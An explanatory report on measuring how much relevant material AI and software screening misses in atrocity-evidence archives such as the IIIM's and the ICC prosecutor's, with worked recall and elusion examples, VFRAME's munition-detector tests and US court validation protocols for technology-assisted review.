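# Validating AI Screening of Atrocity Evidence

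## What does AI screening of atrocity evidence do, and what is a missed item?

AI screening of atrocity evidence uses software to choose which documents, images and recordings people review when they investigate war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide. Investigators use it because they have more material than they can go through. It saves time by leaving most of an archive unreviewed, but some of that material will matter, and a missed item may be one that would have convicted someone. Validation means measuring how much relevant material the screening misses. Lawyers in civil litigation have been doing this for about fifteen years, mostly on business records in disputes over money.

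One such archive belongs to the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism for Syria (IIIM), which the UN General Assembly created in December 2016. The IIIM collects and preserves evidence of crimes committed by all sides since March 2011 and prepares case files from it. It cannot charge or try anyone, so prosecutors bring cases in national courts and ask the IIIM for whatever it holds on them. The archive had reached 280 terabytes by mid-2025, according to the IIIM's *Bulletin #13*.

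The IIIM's *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026) puts the demand on that archive at 544 requests from 17 jurisdictions by 31 January 2026, 107 of them in the preceding twelve months. The requests concern 362 investigations and prosecutions, and the IIIM had assisted with 259. Its regular budget has not grown since 2020, and the budget proposed for 2026 was 14.5% below the 2025 level, with 12 fewer posts. At the end of January it had 54 of its 60 regular posts filled and another 16 funded by voluntary contributions. That is roughly one person, counting security and witness-protection staff, for every four terabytes in the archive.

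The IIIM says that, as a result, it has narrowed the scope of searches in its own repository, declined requests for analysis and for witness interviews, and taken longer to reply. So people there already choose what to read now, what to leave for later and what, in practice, never to read, with or without AI. Screening software changes how an institution makes that choice. It can also make the choice measurable, which an analyst's search terms usually are not.

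### The path of one item

Suppose an archive like the IIIM's receives a hard drive containing a scan of a typed order from a Syrian intelligence branch to move eleven detainees. The order is one item, meaning a single document, image, video, audio file or message. The IIIM would log the whole drive as one "property", its word for a batch of evidence from one source. It processed 96 properties in 2025, but the number of items is hard to infer from that because one property may be a full drive and another the record of a single interview.

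In Just Security's *Making Tech Work for Global Criminal Justice*, the head of the IIIM's information systems and evidence management describes the next step, optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the image of a page into searchable text. Everything later depends on OCR, and no OCR program can make up for a bad scan. Early on, IIIM staff compared several OCR methods on documents in different languages, fonts and conditions, because no single program was best for all of them.

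For a video, transcription takes the place of OCR. The IIIM put off automatic transcription for years because of the cost and because it did not want to share confidential recordings with a cloud company. Open-source AI models then removed both obstacles. They run on the IIIM's own offline machines, detect the spoken language, and can process recordings with noise and several voices.

The next step is machine translation, for readers who do not know Arabic. It cannot repair garbled text either. Staff can load the translation into a document-review platform, where an analyst can view it beside the original.

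Archives that use scoring do it at this point. A program scores each item by how likely it is to be relevant, and the score determines the item's place in the queue. The *Just Security* article describes no such step at the IIIM, where analysts search and tag, but scoring would fit here. Every earlier error would carry over into it. If a fold in the paper has garbled the branch's number, the order may score low, and a keyword search for that branch will miss it too. The scoring software may still be working as designed, because the error occurred two steps earlier.

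If the order does rank near the top, an investigator reads it, tags it and compares it with other material. It might then go into what the IIIM calls an analytical product, such as a brief on how commands travelled from Damascus to local detention facilities. The IIIM's study of the detention system covered over 100 facilities and drew on more than 300 witness interviews, along with forensic and government records. Finally, the order goes to a prosecutor who has asked for such material, if whoever supplied the drive consents.

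### Counting the misses

A relevant item is one that a qualified investigator would want to read for the question at hand. The transfer order, for example, is relevant to a case about detention but probably useless to one about an air strike. The IIIM has had 544 requests, each with its own question. Its head of information systems warns that anyone who expects AI to pick the most "relevant" items out of 100,000 videos will be disappointed, since such tools "can't yet read our minds". Current models can apply a written question to every transcript in a collection, but a person still has to write the question.

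Suppose an archive holds 1,000 items, of which 50 are relevant, and the software flags 100 for people to read.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for reading | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Discard set | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Whole archive | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence, which lawyers also call richness, is the share of the whole archive that is relevant: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of all relevant items that the review found: 40 of 50, or 80%.
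- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact relevant: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- The discard set is everything screened out of human review, here 900 items. An atrocity archive normally keeps them, unread.
- Elusion is the share of the discard set that is relevant: 10 of 900, or 1.1%.

The ten relevant items in the discard set are the missed items. In a real archive, nobody knows this number, so reviewers have to estimate it by reading a random sample.

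Recall and elusion describe the same ten missed items but give very different impressions. The software missed one in five relevant items, yet only 1.1% of the items it set aside were relevant, which sounds like a success. The gap widens as relevant items become rarer. In an archive with a prevalence of 0.5%, a program that flagged nothing would have a recall of zero and an elusion of 0.5%, less than half the figure in the example. Overall accuracy is misleading in the same way. The software in the table sorted 930 of the 1,000 items correctly, but software that flagged nothing would have sorted 950 correctly.

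Recall also depends on how far down the ranking reviewers read. Suppose they go on to read the next 200 items in order of score and find six more relevant ones. Recall rises to 46 of 50, or 92%, and precision falls to 46 of 300, about 15%, because the other 194 items were irrelevant. A company in a contract dispute might reasonably decide that six more items don't justify the extra reading, while a prosecutor in a murder case might gladly have it done if staff were available.

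People are tempted to draw the line early because it saves so much reviewing time. At seven minutes each, 100,000 videos would take one person between six and seven working years to watch once. If software flagged a tenth of them, as in the table, watching the flagged videos would take about eight months.

### Three kinds of software

In what lawyers call technology-assisted review (TAR), software learns from human decisions or written instructions which items people should read. Programs differ in what people must provide and when.

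The oldest approach is to train a classifier once. Reviewers label perhaps a couple of thousand items as relevant or not, and the software learns which words or visual features separate the two groups. It then scores the rest of the archive by that fixed rule, which is easy to test and treats every item alike. But the rule reflects only the training set, and an archive that takes in new hard drives every month may gradually come to differ from that set.

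In continuous active learning, the software keeps updating its ranking rule throughout the review. It starts from a few examples and presents a batch of the highest-ranked unread items. People review the batch, and the software retrains on their decisions before selecting the next one. The process has no built-in stopping point, so someone has to decide when new batches contain too few relevant items to justify continuing.

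Lawyers have long argued over which of the two workflows is cheaper. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, showed that the answer depends mostly on whether a decision made for training costs more than one made during ordinary review. Prevalence, the difficulty of the task and the size of the collection also affect it. According to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), a single continuous process is usually cheaper when all reading costs the same, but usually not when costs differ. Costs probably do differ in atrocity work, because few analysts both read Syrian military Arabic and know the elements of a crime against humanity. It may make sense to have such an analyst label a training set and leave most of the reading to others.

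A large language model can start screening from written criteria, without labelled examples. An investigator writes an instruction such as "mark any document that orders, reports or records the movement of detainees", and the model applies it to each item, often giving a reason for its answer. Investigators can therefore start again quickly when a prosecutor has a new question. The results now depend on the wording of the instruction instead of on training examples. The model may miss a memo that calls prisoners "guests" unless it recognises the euphemism or the instruction covers it. People still have to judge a sample of items themselves to tell how many the model missed. Researchers are now comparing this approach with older ones on lawsuit documents, as in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026).

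### Read first, read later, never read

All these programs can produce a score. The institution using the program decides what to do with low-scoring items, and the meaning of a miss depends on that decision.

If the software only ranks items, a low score delays an item's review but doesn't remove it from the queue. A transfer order at position 90,000 is missed only if reviewers stop before they reach it, which they nearly always do. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* includes a calculation in which reviewers read down a ranked list until they have found 80% of the relevant documents. Everything below that point is a discard set, even though no one decided to discard it.

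Deferring means setting items aside but keeping them available for later review. A new request, a new name or a better OCR program can prompt people to look at them again. The IIIM works like this to some extent. Some requests call for repeated searches as the repository grows, which is partly why it worked on 179 requests in a year that brought 107 new ones. A missed item that was deferred can still be found, though a trial may end or a witness may die first. Returning to deferred items also takes staff time, which an institution that is already narrowing its searches does not have, so some items may never be reviewed even though no one decided to exclude them.

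Excluding an item puts it out of reach. Deletion does this, though a body with a mandate to preserve evidence should rarely delete anything. Handover can do it less visibly, because a prosecutor in Stockholm or Koblenz receives the material that the IIIM selected and cannot re-rank or search what stayed in the repository. An item that is only deferred for the archive is therefore excluded for the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. A miss rate that is acceptable for a reading queue may be far too high for a handover.

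### A missed item and an unpunished crime

In June 2019 a Syrian friend showed the genocide scholar Uğur Ümit Üngör a video in a Paris café. It was one of 27 that show men from Syrian military intelligence and an allied militia killing 288 civilians in Tadamon, a district of Damascus, in April 2013. In New Lines' *How a Massacre of Nearly 300 in Syria Was Revealed*, Üngör and a colleague, Annsar Shahhoud, describe how they identified the killers. The uniforms had no insignia, and the killers did not address one another by name. A date stamp on one file gave the day. The researchers looked through Facebook pages of soldiers and militiamen for months, until they recognised the main shooter in a photo of military intelligence's Branch 227. A scar across the left eyebrow matched, and they named him as Amjad Youssef.

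Whether a miss would have mattered here depends on which item was missed. Three of the videos, about seven minutes each, show the same two men shooting people in daylight. If screening had missed one of these, the researchers might still have got the face they needed from another, but if it had missed all three, they might never have had a face to look for. Recall measures these losses only by the number of files missed, giving every file equal weight.

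The Facebook photo is a harder case. A picture of intelligence officers would probably score low in a search for executions. This one became decisive only because two people had already spent months looking at the killer's face, a circumstance that no fixed rule for relevance would have covered.

People can also pass over such evidence. The videos became known because someone found them on a laptop and did not ignore them. One of the researchers told the magazine zenith that the man could have closed the laptop and carried on with his life, and the interviewer replied that perhaps many did.

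Finding the evidence did not lead to punishment either. Amnesty UK reports that the researchers gave all 27 videos and their dossier to the Dutch, German and French police. For years, those forces could not act against a suspect living in Assad's Syria. The Syrian authorities announced Youssef's arrest on 24 April 2026, more than a year after Assad's government fell, according to Newsday (2026). His file reached the public prosecutor on 8 November, ahead of referral to an investigating judge, according to Emarat Al Youm's *قُتِل فيها 500 مدني.. محاكمة أمجد يوسف في "مجزرة التضامن"* (2026).

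Other suspects are still at large. That same month a Damascus court opened the trial of 26 leading figures of the old government. Almahmoud (2026), in *رديف مصطفى*, a report for the Syrian state news agency, writes that 24 of them are being tried in absentia. The accused include Bashar al-Assad, who fled to Russia, and Ali Mamlouk, once one of his most senior security chiefs, according to Hamadeh (2026), in *Syrie : 26 accusés jugés à Damas pour crimes de guerre*. An archive with perfect recall might help convict the absent 24, but they would still have to be arrested before they could be imprisoned.

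## Which tools are in use, and what error rates have been published?

Institutions that screen atrocity evidence have published a fair amount about what their software does but very little about how often it misses something. Only one of the five tools in the table has published test counts that let an outsider calculate recall, and that tool recognises a single kind of cluster munition. It and one other tool come from VFRAME, which builds image-recognition software for human rights investigators. Two more belong to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries people for crimes such as genocide. The fifth belongs to the IIIM.

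| Tool | Takes in | Gives out | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFRAME's RBK-250 detector (2022 pilot) | Over 3 million videos from Syria | Over 1,000 videos showing this cluster bomb | None found |
| VFRAME's 9N235/9N210 detector (2023) | Photos and video frames | Boxes around suspected submunitions, with confidence scores | Recall 98.9%, precision 97.1%, on the developers' own test set |
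| OTPLink, ICC prosecutor (since May 2023) | Submissions from victims, witnesses, NGOs and states | "Greater insights into the information received" | None found |
| RelativityOne, ICC prosecutor (contract from 2022) | Evidence the office has collected | A platform for managing, reviewing and analysing it | None found |
| Automated matching, IIIM (reported February 2026) | Information on missing people from different sources | Possible matches | None found |

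An institution may have tested a tool marked "None found" and kept the results to itself. For example, the article in Just Security describes how the IIIM compared OCR programs, a method the IIIM considers worth sharing with similar bodies, but gives no figures. Nothing in the public descriptions of these five tools indicates that anyone reads a sample of what the software rejected or ranked low.

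### Cluster bombs in three million videos

Mnemonic, an organisation that preserves footage of human rights violations, runs the Syrian Archive. According to *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), the archive holds about 350,000 hours of video, which would take one person around 190 working years to watch. VFRAME, directed by the programmer Adam Harvey, has been building object detectors for the archive since 2018. An object detector draws a box around anything in a picture that resembles the object it was trained to find, and gives each box a confidence score.

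VFRAME had too few images of the weapons to train its detectors. Its software needs at least 2,000 distinct images of each type of cluster munition, and ideally five times as many, according to The Economist's *Catching war criminals*. Most objects of interest in a war appear in only a handful of videos, often shot on low-resolution cameras in extreme circumstances, according to the project's archive entry at Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation. Students and researchers at Berkeley helped to label hundreds of examples by hand. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports that this still wasn't enough, so the team used 3D modelling software to make realistic pictures of munitions.

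*Objects of violence* (Kermode, Akturk and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar method used by Forensic Architecture, a research group that investigates state violence. The group trained image classifiers on a mixture of photographs and computer-generated pictures, then used them in two investigations, one into a tear gas grenade fired at civilians and one into allegations of a military presence in Ukraine in 2014.

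VFRAME's first successful pilot on the Syrian Archive came in 2022. Harvey, Evans and LaPlace report in *VFRAME* that it found over 1,000 videos containing the RBK-250, a cluster bomb, among more than 3 million videos and roughly 10 billion frames. Meedan's *Using AI to investigate weapons trafficking and human rights violations* reports cluster munitions in around 1,000 videos, with about 3.5 million processed by then.

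Harvey and his colleagues say this task would otherwise be impossible, which seems right. But the number of hits doesn't measure recall. Finding 1,000 videos of the RBK-250 is a recall of 80% if the archive contains 1,250 of them, but only 10% if it contains 10,000. To estimate recall, someone would have to watch a random sample of the videos in which the software detected nothing. The published accounts describe people confirming what the software found, which measures only precision.

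Checking such a sample would be slow because the videos in question are so rare. If the software missed as many videos as it found, a random sample of 3,000 rejected videos would contain one miss on average. At seven minutes each, the sample would take one person 350 hours to watch, which is more than two months of work, and the resulting estimate would still be very rough.

The detector also changes as people use it. Nesta reports that when researchers tag munitions in the archive's videos, the tagged frames are added to the training data. This probably improves the detector, though mostly at recognising munitions in footage like that in which people have already found them. If the detector misses a munition and nobody watches the video, that video can't be used to correct it. Each round of training produces a slightly different detector, so a test result is valid only for the version tested,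 though it gives some indication of how the next will perform.

### One detector with test counts

A later VFRAME detector is the exception in the table. Harvey and LeBrun (2023) explain in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* how they built it with Tech 4 Tracing, a non-profit arms control group, and tested it. It detects the 9N235 and the 9N210, two nearly identical submunitions (small explosive charges that a cluster rocket scatters over an area). Both are common in the war in Ukraine. A design flaw stops many of them from exploding, and they often end up stuck in soft ground with their six black tail fins pointing upwards.

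In early 2022 the two teams visited a military bomb-disposal centre in Europe and photographed a real submunition, emptied of explosive, on a turntable. They combined about 200 photographs into a 3D model accurate to less than a millimetre. They rendered more than 10,000 training images from the model, varying the light, lens, dirt and damage. They also used the model to 3D-print life-size plastic replicas that they could photograph safely outdoors.

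The replicas addressed a problem with testing. A detector that has learned from rendered images will also do very well on rendered test images, because both share the same artificial textures. Harvey and LeBrun warn that a test of this kind always gives overconfident results. They therefore tested the detector on photographs and video frames of physical objects:

| Source of the test images | Marked submunitions | Share |
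|---|---|---|
| Real submunitions without explosive | 727 | 35% |
| Real submunitions and replicas together | 722 | 34% |
| Replicas only | 606 | 29% |
| Social media | 44 | 2% |
| Total | 2,099 | 100% |

The detector found 2,076 of the 2,099, missed 23 and raised 63 false alarms, for a recall of 98.9% and a precision of 97.1%. Harvey and LeBrun combine these into an F1 score of 0.98, measured with the software set to report anything it scored at 0.641 or higher.

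These numbers are excellent, and the test wasn't easy. The developers sought images from different seasons, terrains and cameras, and included a partly exploded submunition photographed on a field mission to Ukraine. In a separate staged scene, the detector did not flag several similar-looking objects made of the same material as the replicas.

The test may not have resembled an investigator's archive. Investigators mostly search footage that strangers filmed and uploaded, but only 44 of the 2,099 examples came from social media. Harvey and LeBrun show some successful detections in social media photos, including one of a submunition still lodged in its rocket, but they don't break down the 23 misses by source. Recall on these photos could therefore be anywhere from 48%, if they account for all 23 misses, to 100%, if they account for none. The low end is unlikely, but the published counts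 don't exclude it. Even a perfect score on 44 examples would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of over 6%.

The examples are also not fully independent. Each is one marked object in one image, and some of the images are video frames. Two frames a second apart show almost the same thing, so a detector that succeeds on one will nearly always succeed on the other. But investigators want to find videos, not frames, and one detection is enough to flag a video. Recall per video might therefore be higher than 98.9% for long, clear footage and much lower for clips in which the object appears for half a second, but the test can't determine this.

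The detector ignores some submunition remains by design. A 9N235 without its nose and fins is just a metal tube, and a detector that flagged metal tubes would produce too many false alarms. Harvey and LeBrun chose not to detect such remains, though they noted that mine clearers would probably want them detected. An investigator looking for evidence of an attack might too. The effect on a real archive depends on how many of its submunitions are badly broken, which nobody knows in advance.

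Precision carries over even less well, because the test set was full of submunitions and an archive is mostly streets, faces and sky. A detector that raised a false alarm on only one frame in 100,000 would still raise 100,000 false alarms in 10 billion frames. Reviewers could group these by video to get through them faster, but they should not expect 97 out of every 100 alarms to be real.

Error rates also depend on the detector's confidence threshold. For a collection of a million videos, Harvey and LeBrun suggest looking first at detections above 90% confidence, then at weaker ones, around 79%, "when time permits". Both thresholds are stricter than the 0.641 used for the F1 score, and no one has published the recall at either, even for the test set, so an archive that followed this advice and ran out of time would have no recall figure to refer to.

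According to the article, the recommended version of the detector processes 43 frames per second on a powerful workstation, so one machine would need more than seven years to process 10 billion frames. Anyone screening on this scale has to use many machines, run the smaller version, which processes up to 187 frames per second, or skip frames. Either of the last two options could miss munitions that the tested version would have caught.

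Harvey and LeBrun acknowledge that their numbers depend entirely on "a test dataset that is not transparently disclosed", and that developers in this field can too easily claim high success rates. They haven't published the dataset because realistic fakes could feed misinformation and field photos could reveal sensitive locations. They proposed that a voluntary committee from several organisations certify test sets, so that developers couldn't design their own tests.

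Detectors tend to score lower on images collected separately from their training data. Researchers at Binghamton University trained a detector for a small plastic landmine, the PFM-1, and tested it on new images of an inert mine and of painted replicas. One of them told R&D World that testing on entirely separate data gives a better idea of performance in the field. Precision and recall were between 75% and 80% on the replicas and slightly lower on the inert mine. These results suggest caution about VFRAME's test, in which many of the examples were replicas made from the same scan as the training images. They don't show that VFRAME's detector would drop by 20 points, because the Binghamton test used a different object, photographed from drones.

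### The ICC prosecutor's platform

The ICC prosecutor's tools cover far more material than any munition detector, but much less is known about how well they work. In 2022, the office started Project Harmony, an EU co-funded rebuild of its evidence systems. The *Office of the Prosecutor Annual Report 2023* (2023) lists three parts: OTPLink, OTP eDiscovery and eVault. eVault, in use since August 2023, is a central store for electronic evidence, a role that doesn't require screening.

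OTPLink is a web portal where anyone from a survivor to a government can send the ICC Office of the Prosecutor information about crimes. At its launch on 24 May 2023, the then prosecutor, Karim Khan, said that AI and machine learning would significantly reduce the time needed to review submissions and act on them. The office's announcement, *ICC Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC announces launch of advanced evidence submission*, also describes a digital chain of custody, a tamper-proof record of how the office received and handled each file. This record helps to show that a file is authentic but doesn't affect whether anyone opens it.

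It isn't clear from these statements whether the software sorts submissions by topic, ranks them or filters some out. Ranking or filtering could leave submissions unread. A critic writing on Afronomicslaw complained that the portal was available only in English, which may prevent some evidence from being submitted at all.

The office chose RelativityOne, a cloud platform also common in civil litigation, for review and analysis. The court signed a five-year contract worth $2.5 million in 2022, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a 2026 article on the website Justice Info. Lawyers can use the platform as an ordinary searchable database or have it rank documents, but the public accounts don't show which the prosecutor's staff do. The office has said that Project Harmony will increase efficiency and reduce "human bias", but without published tests, outsiders can't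 tell whether it does either.

Khan had led a similar effort as the first head of UNITAD, the UN team that investigated the crimes of the Islamic State group in Iraq. UNITAD invested heavily in technology, and Microsoft was an important supplier. When Khan moved to The Hague, David Husman, a technology specialist from UNITAD, joined him. Benjamin Thorne, a criminal law scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the ICC office was applying existing products and services, perhaps with some tailoring, despite its talk of global leadership. If so, tests of those products elsewhere are a reasonable starting point, though they probably used very different material.

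### What happens to test results when the supplier changes

The ICC may soon have to replace some of this software. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Khan, and later on judges and deputy prosecutors, over the court's investigations in Palestine and Afghanistan. American companies that provide services to sanctioned people risk heavy penalties. Court staff began backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with the court. In October 2025 the ICC confirmed it was switching from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, an open-source German alternative.

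In September 2026 the ICC decided to give up every information system owned by a company under American jurisdiction, according to CNews's *Больше никакой Америки* (2026), a Russian trade report. Ten days later, CNews's *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had dropped its contracts with the court. By 25 September the ICC had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

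On 9 October 2026 the US government put the court itself on its sanctions list. The notice, OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), came with a licence for certain transactions involving "telecommunications and enterprise software". American IT companies may keep supplying, developing and maintaining such software for the court, with no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its report cites the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. Anderson writes in *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) that the court and its supporters face a six-month ultimatum, which would run out in April 2027. So the ICC can apparently keep its American software for now, but would be unwise to count on keeping it. It is unclear what will happen to RelativityOne, whose contract should end in 2027 anyway.

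A recall figure applies only to the combination of software, settings, archive and question on which it was measured, and a new supplier changes at least the first two. The new OCR will misread different pages, and the new ranking model will put items in a different order. A score of 0.7 may not mean what it did before, so staff who had been reading everything above 0.7 would need a new cut-off. Smaller changes of the same kind can occur with the same supplier when a cloud company updates its model.

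Investigators who have read a random sample of the archive and recorded which items are relevant can reuse those judgments when they change systems. They can run the new system on the same sample and compare its recall with the old system's. They can also read the items on which the two systems disagree, which is a good way to find what the old one missed. For this to work, they have to keep the sample out of the new system's training data. They also have to store the sample and their judgments somewhere other than the old supplier's cloud, since they might suddenly lose access to it.

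People who plan migrations tend not to focus on whether searches will return the same documents afterward. In a separate project, the ICC has sought a firm to move case documents and evidence from an older review system, Ringtail, to a new platform for its judicial work. The ICC's *Ringtail/Nuix to JWP Content Migration* requires the transfer to cause "no loss of structure, metadata, or access permissions". A contractor could meet that requirement and still deliver a system in which the same search returns different documents. Comparing a few hundred old searches before and after the move would reveal this with little effort.

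### Matching the missing, and the wider field

The IIIM uses automation for a related task. It reported in February 2026 that it had developed techniques for matching the records it holds about missing people, which come from many sources. A program of this kind might connect a name on a prison transfer list with one in a hospital register from another source. An analyst who read the two documents a year apart could miss the connection.

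The IIIM gives no accuracy figure for the matching and doesn't describe how staff check the results. A false match could lead a family to believe that a relative died in a place where he never was, and a missed match leaves a family waiting, unaware that the archive holds the answer. Staff can't read every pair the program rejects, because two lists of 10,000 names each produce 100 million possible pairs. At a rate of one false match per million pairs, the program would produce about 100 false matches, which staff could check by hand. They could estimate the share of matches it misses by testing it on records they had already linked by other means.

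The IIIM also exchanges knowledge about managing information and records with its UN counterpart for Myanmar, partly to make their infrastructure more similar. Shared infrastructure could make shared tests easier, although Burmese documents would need their own test set.

Many more groups are experimenting. A mapping published in November by Impunity Watch (2025), a non-profit that works on justice after mass violence, covers more than 40 initiatives on four continents. These include evidence analysis and open-source investigation, but also memorial projects and other uses of technology, so the number that screen evidence is well under 40. Ukrainian prosecutors also work with archives too large to read, as did the journalists who used software on Syrian security files after Assad's fall.

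Impunity Watch found that the field was innovating quickly "but without shared ethical standards". It is concerned about consent, inequality, power and the risk of misrepresenting what happened to people, and it wants principles that put victims first. Such principles alone wouldn't produce error rates. A project could obtain every survivor's consent and treat their testimony with great care without knowing how much of it the software had ranked too low for anyone to read. Victims have an interest in knowing that too. Nearly a year later, in *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI*, Bouchebel (2026) still judged that AI in transitional justice seemed to do more to raise questions than to deliver effective results and support for victims.

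## What do courts require of machine review in civil cases?

American courts let a party in a lawsuit use software to choose which documents it hands over, as long as the party can show that its search was reasonable. Lawyers call a review that passes this test defensible. Judges have generally avoided setting a minimum recall. Whether the other side sees the recall figure depends largely on what the two sides agreed beforehand.

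### The duty to search

In an American civil case, each side can send the other written requests for documents. The side that receives a request searches its files and hands over whatever matches, except privileged material such as advice from its lawyers. Lawyers call this stage discovery and call a matching document "responsive", which here means relevant.

This arrangement has a weakness, because the documents may hurt the party searching for them. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure partly addresses this by making a lawyer answerable for the response. The lawyer must sign it, which certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports it.

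Courts don't require parties to certify that a machine search found everything. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, quote a federal court's 2014 statement that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process". Rule 26 limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents would help resolve the issues, and whether the burden of finding them outweighs the benefit.

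Ahmadia and colleagues cite a Kansas case in which handling about 322,500 documents cost $791,700, or roughly $2.45 each. Few judges would make a company spend that much on a claim worth $500,000.

### From permission to measurement

In October 2011 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, wrote in a legal magazine that until a court ruled on review software, lawyers would have to take his article as a sign of judicial approval. Peck himself then ruled on it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a suit by five women against an advertising conglomerate in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. He held that computer-assisted review was an acceptable way to search "in appropriate cases".

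He did not approve a stopping point in advance. He thought no one could see where the ranking dropped from highly relevant documents to marginal ones until the lawyers had trained the software and checked its results.

In 2015 Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that it was "now black letter law" that courts would permit a party to use TAR if it wanted to. A further order in that case set up a validation protocol to determine whether each side had handed over enough. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) lists similar approvals from Ireland, Australia and England, including *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), the main English authority. Once courts had accepted the software, lawyers argued mostly about how to tell whether it had worked.

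### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The most detailed answer comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, in which Gilbert (2018) ordered every party to validate its review in the same way, whether software or people had read the documents. Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the chapter on vetting, signed the order as special master, an expert appointed by a court to handle technical disputes. The steps for a review that used TAR are as follows.

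1. When a party believes it has found substantially everything, it divides its documents into three groups: those it marked responsive, those a person read and rejected, and those the software excluded, which nobody read.
2. It draws 500 documents at random from the first group, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third.
3. It mixes the 3,000 together, removes every sign of where each came from, and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. This lawyer may have worked on the original review but must judge the sample without seeing any earlier decision.
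4. It sends the opponent and the special master a table of the lawyer's decisions and an estimate of recall. It also sends a copy of every responsive document in the sample that the review had missed, apart from privileged ones.
5. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can take that decision to the judge.

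If people have read everything, there is no third group, and the party draws 2,500 documents from the second instead.

Suppose a company has a million documents and gets these results:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Read and rejected by a person | 100,000 | 500 | 20 | 4,000 |
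| Excluded by software, unread | 850,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 8,500 |

The review found 45,000 of an estimated 57,500 responsive documents, for an estimated recall of 78%. Of the estimated 12,500 that the company missed, human reviewers had read and wrongly rejected about a third. A test that sampled only the unread documents would have overlooked those errors and put recall at 84%. An atrocity archive that wants to know what its whole process misses would therefore have to sample the documents rejected by its analysts as well as those rejected by its software.

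The company in this example would also have to give its opponent up to 40 missed documents. This may be the most useful part of the protocol, because recall doesn't measure whether the missed documents matter. The review may be good enough if nearly all of them repeat what the opponent already has, but a recall of 78% is not very reassuring if several are emails about fixing prices.

Gilbert's test is whether the rejected groups still contain "a substantial number of non-marginal, non-duplicative responsive documents", compared with what the review found. If they do, the party continues the review and validates it again. The appendix adds that the novelty and importance of the missed documents matter as well as the recall estimate. Because the test requires a substantial number of missed documents, it suits a price-fixing case, where many emails tend to contain the same evidence, better than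 a murder case that may depend on one signed order.

The protocol also covers only the documents left after a party has applied keywords or other filters, and it assumes that this collection is already adequate. That assumption can hide missed documents. Grossman and Cormack give the example of *In re Biomet*, a 2013 case about hip implants, in which the court concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents", although the search terms had caught only about 60% of the relevant ones. If a review with a recall of 78% followed such a search, the two steps together would find about 47% of the relevant documents.

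Gilbert reduced this risk somewhat. The requesting party could name a limited number of people whose email it wanted the software to rank without filtering it by keyword first. Each party also had to report files it could not process, such as encrypted ones. In an atrocity archive, such a list would include corrupted videos and scans that OCR can't read.

### What later courts asked to see

Other courts reused the approach. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia opened its validation order in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020) almost word for word as Gilbert's does. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), the court supplied a worksheet for estimating how many responsive documents a review had found and missed, how important they were, and where any weakness came from. Knowing the source of a weakness is useful because a poor search term calls for a new search,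 while careless reading calls for better instructions or different readers.

In *Domestic Airline Travel* (2018), according to Ahmadia and colleagues, the metrics revealed significant deficiencies in one party's process. Metrics can also make a review look better than it is. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), running one additional search term over the documents that a review had set aside cast doubt on the elusion test, which relies on a random sample of those documents. Such a sample can easily miss a small cluster of related documents that a well-chosen search term would find.

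In a 2024 case about sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the parties agreed that Uber would disclose recall and prevalence but disagreed about whether it also had to disclose the underlying counts. The counts help readers judge the result, since a recall of 80% could mean that the review found 8 of 10 relevant documents in the sample or 800 of 1,000. The court required disclosure of recall and prevalence but declined to specify a percentage for either.

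In *Insulin Pricing* (2025), both sides accepted that the software needed validation but disagreed about which documents the test should cover. Judging by the *Biomet* figures, the choice of documents can affect the result more than the choice of software.

### Two California cases in 2026

Courts have now had to consider the use of large language models to determine whether documents are responsive without a person reviewing each one. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case brought by Premium subscribers, LinkedIn planned to filter the files of 19 people with 25 search strings, then run the remaining 204,444 documents through Relativity aiR, which follows written instructions. The tool would make the final decision on responsiveness, and people would check samples.

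The subscribers asked for the estimated elusion, the error rate and the number of people checking the results. They also wanted LinkedIn to run the tool on all 19 people's files without filtering them first. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 30 June 2026. She considered the full search disproportionate because two of the 19 people alone had about 800 gigabytes of files. She treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review (TAR), and the parties had agreed to disclose only whether they were using TAR. To get more information, the subscribers would have had to point to a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn handed over.

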